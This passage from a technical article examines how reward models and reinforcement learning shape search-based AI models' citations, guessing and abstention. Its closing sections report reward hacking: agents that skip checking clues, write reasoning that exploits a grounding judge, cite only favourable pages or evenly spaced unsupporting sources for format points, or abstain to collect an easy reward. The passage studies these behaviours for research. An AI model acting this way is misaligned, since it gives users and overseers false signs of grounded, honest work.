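Sparrow's developers kept this second prediction and added two more safeguards. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* gives the full loss, which for k responses to the same message amounts to:

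loss = α × L_support + (1 − α) × L_choice + β × (r₁ + … + r_k)²

L_support penalizes wrong predictions about support and plausibility, and L_choice penalizes failing to predict which response the rater chose. The constants α and β set the weights. The last term keeps the average score near zero by discouraging scores from drifting up or down together.

One of the two safeguards was a distractor, a response chosen at random from another conversation. The developers added one to each comparison and counted the rater's choice as better. As with the answers borrowed from other prompts in *RRM*, the model learns to penalise off-topic answers, but not unsupported answers to the right question.

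The other safeguard applied when raters marked every response as bad. Training then proceeded as if the comparison had contained one more option with a fixed score of zero, and the rater had chosen it. For two bad responses with scores r₁ and r₂, the penalty is:

L_choice = log(1 + e^r₁ + e^r₂)

When a rater rejects both responses, the penalty is about 1.86 if both score 1 and about 0.24 if both score −2. Training therefore pushes both scores below zero, even though the rater gave no reason to rank one above the other. This gives the scores the reference point they lacked, because zero now separates responses that raters found acceptable from those they would have rejected.

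Sparrow made little use of that reference point, since it showed its highest-scoring draft even when every score was below zero. The loss also included the prediction about support only for responses with evidence, so a search-based draft could get a bad label for a poor source, but a draft from memory could not get one for having no source. The developers report that the preference model gave lower scores to responses with low-quality evidence, which helps explain why a draft from memory could win after a poor search.

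### Checking support separately

When a reranker gives each answer a single score, high fluency can outweigh weak support. Measuring support separately, before combining it with anything else, prevents this. Gao, Yen and colleagues used an early version of this check in ALCE, their 2023 benchmark for answers with citations. For each question, they generated four answers, automatically estimated the share of each answer's statements that its citations supported, and chose the answer with the highest share.

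In the same year, Asai, Wu and colleagues introduced Self-RAG, a model that grades its own passages for relevance, support and usefulness. A developer can change the weight of each grade without retraining the model. Giving support more weight made the citations more precise but the text less fluent, so developers face a trade-off even when good sources exist. When no draft has support, the weight makes no difference, as in the earlier numerical example.

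*GRACE* (2026) trains the model that writes answers to judge the evidence first. It rewards the model for following the required format, then for judging correctly whether the documents are sufficient. When they are sufficient, the model must name the sentences that support its answer. When they aren't, it may give its best answer from memory with a warning, but that answer earns no reward for its content. A reranker could use the same order, so that an answer from memory would gain nothing from being fluent.

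Under the simplest rule, the system discards drafts that fail a support check, shows the most fluent of the rest, and abstains if none remain. With a perfect checker, it would never show an unsupported answer, however many drafts it wrote. But real checkers make mistakes, and with more drafts there are more chances for an unsupported one to pass.

Suppose that a checker wrongly passes 5% of unsupported answers and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. The system writes 64 drafts, of which eight are supported after a good search and none after a failed one. It could check every draft and then choose by fluency, or let the reranker choose first and check only the winner. If the checker's mistakes are independent, fluency is unrelated to support, and the reranker puts a supported draft first after a good search, the outcomes are:

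| Outcome | Check all drafts, then choose by fluency | Choose first, then check the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Failed search: unsupported answer shown | 96% | 5% |
| Good search: unsupported answer shown | About 28% | 0% |
| Good search: needless abstention | Almost never | 10% |

Checking every draft first does much worse after a failed search than checking only the winner, because at least one of 64 unsupported drafts will probably pass. It also does badly after a good search, because about three unsupported drafts pass along with about seven supported ones, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Checking only the winner avoids both problems but depends on a reranker that already favours supported answers.

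The 5% is probably too low for a winning draft. Selection favours persuasive answers, which the checker may also be most likely to wrongly accept, as the fluent, unfaithful responses in the legal study suggest. The errors will also tend to occur together, since several drafts may contain the same misreading of a sentence. That would lower the 96% in practice, but supported drafts would also be rejected together more often.

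A support check also can't detect that a document is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tests this by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. A draft that repeats the wrong answer is fully supported by the passage, but the test counts only abstention as correct. Two of the five methods it compares ask the model the question again without any documents, then use that answer for comparison. A disagreement could mean that the document is wrong, but it could equally mean that the document is right and the model's memory is out of date.

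### Setting a cut-off for abstention

Setting a threshold on the reward model's score takes less work than adding a separate checker because the score already exists. GopherCite's single cut-off raised the share of good answers from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5, but the system declined about 30% of the questions. Natural Questions' own answers were good only 83.5% of the time, but they covered every question.

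Most of those questions had a good source, so the cut-off mainly removed answers that misused the evidence. The same cut-off may not suit searches that fail to find a good source.

In the numerical example, the winner of four unsupported drafts scores 0.91 on average and the winner of 64 scores 1.30, so a cut-off of 1.0 stops the first but lets the second through. Individual winners vary around these averages, so some get through even in small pools:

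| Number of drafts | Chance that an unsupported winner passes a cut-off of 1.0 | Cut-off that would let only 5% through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.27 |
| 16 | 78% | 1.42 |
| 64 | 99.8% | 1.55 |

A developer who increases the number of drafts therefore has to set the cut-off again, using questions whose supporting documents are missing. In the example, raising it to 1.55 would lose only partly supported answers, such as the one that scored 1.1, because every fully supported answer scores at least 2 unless its fluency is negative. In real systems, the scores of good and bad answers overlap much more. On Natural Questions, GopherCite's cut-off removed slightly more good answers than bad ones.

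Requiring support first would make the number of drafts irrelevant in the example, because fluency cannot change a support value of 0 to 1. This works only if the checker measures support correctly. A cut-off on the combined score fails when an unsupported answer is fluent enough to pass it. Both failures become more common with more drafts, so writing fewer drafts is a partial remedy when a search returns little.

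A cut-off has another weakness. Because pairwise training can't detect the amount b(q) that a model adds to every answer to question q, the same cut-off may be strict for one question and lenient for another. Sparrow's zero-scoring option and GopherCite's prediction of support both reduce this problem. A system could also avoid it by adding a standard abstention to every pool and showing a draft y only if

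r(q, y) > r(q, "I could not find this")

b(q) is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. The comparison also guarantees that an abstention is available, even if the generator never writes one. But this method works only if the reward model has learned to rank abstentions according to the evidence. Most general reward models would rank the abstention below almost any attempt to answer.

RAGferee's 12-billion-parameter model would be a much better choice, since it preferred the abstention in 82.8% of unanswerable pairs. But the abstention has to beat every draft in the pool. If the model's errors were independent, the abstention would beat all four invented answers in a pool only 47% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a model that detects the missing evidence when judging one draft will tend to detect it when judging the others. Neither Coman and colleagues nor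 Franzone and colleagues report results for pools of this kind.

A reranker trained to favour abstentions too strongly would also make mistakes, because generators often abstain when they shouldn't. The four models studied by Franzone and colleagues attempted an answer only 81.2% of the time when the supporting passage was the only text they had. With other passages added, the rate fell to between 70% and 79%. Even a modest pool of candidate answers will therefore usually contain a needless abstention after a successful search. The reranker has to reject that abstention but choose an almost identical one when the search has failed, so developers need to test any cut-off or support check on questions of both kinds.

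## What happens when the same score trains the assistant?

A reranker with a flawed score can only pick from drafts that the assistant would have written anyway. If developers use the same score for reinforcement learning, the flaw can change the drafts themselves, because training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An assistant trained on a score that favors unsupported answers can therefore produce them more often, even when it writes only one draft.

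Many search agents learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, a scorer gives each a reward, and training compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose a search has failed and a group of eight answers contains one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. If only a right answer earns a point, the lucky guess has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven answers have −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong guesses.

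If each wrong guess instead loses a point, the advantages become +1.98 for the lucky guess, −0.90 for each wrong guess and +0.54 for each abstention. A perfect reranker would show the lucky guess under either scoring rule and leave the model unchanged for the next question, but reinforcement learning produces a different model under each rule.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring can encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three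 times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold for deciding when an unsupported answer is worth showing also determines which answers training encourages. A penalty of 9 points, for example, makes guessing worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. For a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, although the paper misprints it as 2.

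Developers can get the same effect as an error penalty by rewarding abstention. Adding c to every reward and dividing by 1 + c turns the rewards for right, wrong and abstaining from (1, −c, 0) into (1, 0, c/(1 + c)). GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so both versions give identical advantages. For example, a penalty of 1 for errors is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for abstaining.

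Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still score it below a fair answer containing invented details. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a higher score when the search fails to settle the question. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

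The argument identifies the best strategy under a scoring rule, but doesn't measure how much guessing any particular model learned from one. It also concerns graders that check correctness. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on people's choices could add a second incentive.

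### What search agents learn from the final answer alone

Developers often train search agents on difficult questions with short, known answers, and reward them only when the final answer matches. Matches are easy to check, but an agent can earn the full reward without finding evidence for most parts of the question.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, measured how reinforcement learning on the final answer alone affected a 30-billion-parameter agent that had already learned from example searches. They took questions from BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, and kept those that every version of the agent answered correctly. A complete solution to each question had to establish about ten statements. The agent's cited pages supported an average of 6.2 of these statements before the reinforcement learning and 5.3 after it.

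The agent had learned a shortcut. It often found a likely answer from the last few clues in a question and didn't check the others. Across all of BrowseComp, training raised its accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0% when it could use up to 64,000 tokens of text, the limit during training. With twice that limit, training lowered its accuracy from 20.5% to 18.9%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether the reasoning agents wrote after each search was grounded in the documents they had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, the agent Search-R1 answered 43.3% of questions correctly, and its reasoning was grounded 56.4% of the time. DeSA, another agent trained on final answers, was almost as accurate at 42.4%, but its reasoning was grounded only 16.0% of the time. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether an agent used its evidence. The comparison has no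 scores from before training, so unlike the BrowseComp result, it can't show that the reward made grounding worse.

### Rewards for using evidence

To discourage the shortcut, Zhang, Lv and colleagues added a reward for establishing the individual statements. A language model checks three conditions for each statement:

- The agent's final response names the people, places or things involved.
- The pages it cites support the statement.
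- The statement connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

The rubric score is the share of statements that pass all three checks, divided by the best share in the group. The complete reward is:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × rubric score

Here "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. A right answer therefore scores between 0.7 and 1, depending on its evidence.

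Compared with training on the final answer alone, this raised the number of supported statements from 5.3 to 6.6, and the number that also connected to the answer from 4.0 to 5.2. Average accuracy on four search benchmarks rose by 2.6 points at the text limit used in training and by 6.0 points at twice that limit. For a smaller, four-billion-parameter agent, the gains were 5.1 and 8.0 points. The same kind of check supplied both the reward and the measure of support, but a separate test of the final answers measured accuracy.

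Zhou, Feng and colleagues rewarded grounded reasoning directly. They trained a smaller model to imitate a stronger judge's verdicts on whether the agent's reasoning used its documents, then added those verdicts to the final-answer reward with a weight of 0.05. The table compares the average results of different versions of Search-R1 across seven sets of questions.

| What the reward covered | Right answers | Grounded reasoning |
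|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Final answer and output format | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| Final answer and grounding, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Final answer first, grounding added later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Adding the grounding reward after the first pass through the training data gave the most accurate agent. Three repeat runs with different random seeds scored 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the small gain is unlikely to come from one lucky run. Grounding improved from 76.2% to 93.3% on Natural Questions, but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

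The gain in grounding is also less certain because the researchers measured it with the same small model that supplied the reward. That model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 test examples, but the agent could have learned to write in ways that exploit the model's mistakes. Grounding rose most when the researchers rewarded it from the start, but accuracy was lower than when they delayed the reward. They consider this a form of reward hacking.

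Reports of several pages need a different reward because they don't have one short answer to match. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an agent to write research reports using criteria drawn from documents, with citations contributing a fifth of the total reward:

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × format

The F1 score for each claim is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, both of which a language model judges. Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 otherwise. A partly supported claim with a relevant source therefore scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. A factual claim that needs a citation but has none scores 0, while a sentence that needs no citation scores 1.

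On a benchmark of scientific questions, citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 after reinforcement learning, citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2, and the score for covering the required content from 78.4 to 86.4. DR Tulu, a similar agent whose reinforcement learning used about 13 times as much computing time, scored 88.6 for citation precision and 73.7 for citation recall.

These results don't show how much the citation reward contributed. Zhu and colleagues adapted it from DR Tulu, and in their main ablation (a test that removes or replaces parts of a method) they varied the content criteria but kept the mix of rewards the same. The better citations could have come partly from the other four fifths of the reward.

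Rewarding evidence can still leave an agent with an incentive to guess. The formula in *Chaining the Evidence* gives zero reward to both a wrong answer and an abstention, so an agent that has found nothing still does best to guess.

### Rewards for abstaining

*GRACE* uses a staged reward. The model earns 0.5 points for the correct format and another point for correctly judging whether the documents are sufficient. It can earn more for its quotation and answer only if the documents are sufficient.

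This reward still favours answering in doubtful cases. Let q be the chance that the documents are sufficient, and a the extra points the model expects for its quotation and answer. Using the documents has the higher expected reward when

q(1 + a) > 1 − q, which means q > 1 / (2 + a)

If a is 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance is above one third. The table shows how the models did before and after training. "Abstained" includes answers from memory that came with a warning about the missing evidence.

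| Model and test | Answerable: correct, before → after | Unanswerable: abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, both models gave far fewer unsupported answers after training and lost little accuracy on answerable questions. On HotpotQA, Llama changed in the opposite direction. Before training, it failed to answer most answerable questions. Afterwards, it answered most of them but also attempted more than half of the unanswerable ones. The published scores for answerable questions don't separate needless abstentions from wrong answers, so it is unclear how many needless abstentions the training caused.

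Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured needless abstentions. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on answerable questions and on versions of the same questions without the relevant documents. When the documents were missing, the correct response was a fixed abstention phrase. The reward added points for a correct response and subtracted the same number for an incorrect one, and this number grew from 3 to 7 during training.

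One version of the reward also included a relevance term, meant to encourage reasoning that combines several documents. A ranking model scored how relevant the language model's reasoning was to the question, and the term was that score minus the score of the most relevant single document.

| Version of the model | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: needlessly abstained | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
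| Before training | 62.7% | 9.9% | 43.1% |
| Trained without the relevance term | 94.6% | 35.9% | 48.5% |
| Trained with the relevance term | 90.3% | 28.2% | 54.4% |

These are averages over four question sets, and the last two columns come from tests with only relevant documents. After training with the relevance term, the model attempted 9.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 37.3%, but its needless abstentions nearly tripled. It still answered more questions correctly than before, so many of the new abstentions must have replaced wrong answers.

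The results with irrelevant documents mixed in are harder to interpret. On StrategyQA, the paper reports 85.6% needless abstentions and 34.5% correct answers, which can't both be shares of the same responses because they add up to more than 100%.

Rewarding abstention can ruin training, because abstaining is easier to learn than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of only 0.05, an agent without prior training on example searches ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions. In theory, it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. But such an agent rarely completes a search successfully, and it can collect the small reward immediately by abstaining.

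Starting from an agent that had learned from 5,000 example searches prevented this collapse. The researchers also tried setting the abstention reward separately for each question, using the agent's earlier success rate p:

abstention reward = 1 − p^γ

With γ = 0.2, the reward is about 0.45 for a question the agent had answered correctly 5% of the time, and 0.13 for one it had answered correctly half the time. The system lowers these rewards if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises them if it abstains less often. The table gives average results on three sets of questions, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

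| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| Set for each question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

Setting the reward for each question reduced wrong answers by nearly 16 points and right answers by 2.3 points. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about the same amount but lowered right answers by 6.4 points.

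The abstention reward depends on how often the agent succeeded in the past, not on what it found in the current search. An agent could therefore earn a large reward by giving up on a hard question even after retrieving the document that answers it. The results don't show how often this happened, because they don't separate abstentions after successful searches from those after failed ones.

### What an agent can still exploit

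Some of these rewards include rules to stop an agent from raising its score without improving its answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't score higher by citing hundreds. When they removed the requirement that each statement connect to the final answer, the smaller agent learned to find things that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to its answer. Its average accuracy with the larger text limit fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues deduct points for irrelevant citations because an agent could otherwise cite every document it retrieved.

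Rewarding format can reduce an agent's use of evidence. In tests of Search-R1, adding a format reward slightly raised accuracy but cut grounded reasoning from 60.8% to 36.3%. Zhou, Feng and colleagues read some of the agent's output and found that it often moved straight to the next search without discussing what it had retrieved. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and the system forced it to answer.

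The *DEEPRUBRIC* citation reward pays for some features that have nothing to do with support. Its format score is:

format = valid × meaningful × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

The first two terms are the share of citations that point to retrieved text and the share of cited passages long enough to be meaningful. "Spread" is higher when citations are distributed evenly through the report, and "count" reaches its maximum at six different sources. A report can earn up to 0.4 out of 1 by citing six retrieved pages at regular intervals, even if the citations support none of its claims.

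That is less than the 0.6 available for real support, so an agent with good documents should still use them properly. After a failed search, no draft can earn F1 points for supported factual claims. Among drafts that make factual claims anyway, the format score can determine which is rated as having the better citations. The agent gets little practice with failed searches in training, because Zhu and colleagues wrote every question from documents in the collection that the agent searches.

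An agent can also choose its evidence to suit the checker. In *Chaining the Evidence*, the judge checks each statement against the pages that the agent cites, so a page that contradicts the answer won't lower the score if the agent doesn't cite it. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation because it was given only the chosen quotation.

The relevance term used by Rajapakse and de Rijke has a related weakness. The ranking model scores text that the language model wrote, and that text can be relevant without being supported. An invented explanation that closely matches the question could score higher than any real document, although the separate reward for correct answers limits how much the language model gains from this.

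Their reward also includes a score for fluency and general quality from an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. In Coman and colleagues' tests, a Skywork model of the same size rarely preferred an abstention, even when the question was unanswerable. Here, the large bonus for correct abstentions evidently outweighed any bias against abstaining, but the problem could return if a developer gave the quality score more weight.

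Checkers also miss some plain factual errors. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible false ones, and scored both versions. The altered report scored at least as high as the original in 46 cases when the criteria came from the evidence, and in 99 cases when a model wrote the criteria from the question and search results. Reinforcement learning can make such errors more common, because any false statement that earns a high score becomes more likely in later answers. Naboulsi concluded that it is still unproven whether models also learn to invent references this way.
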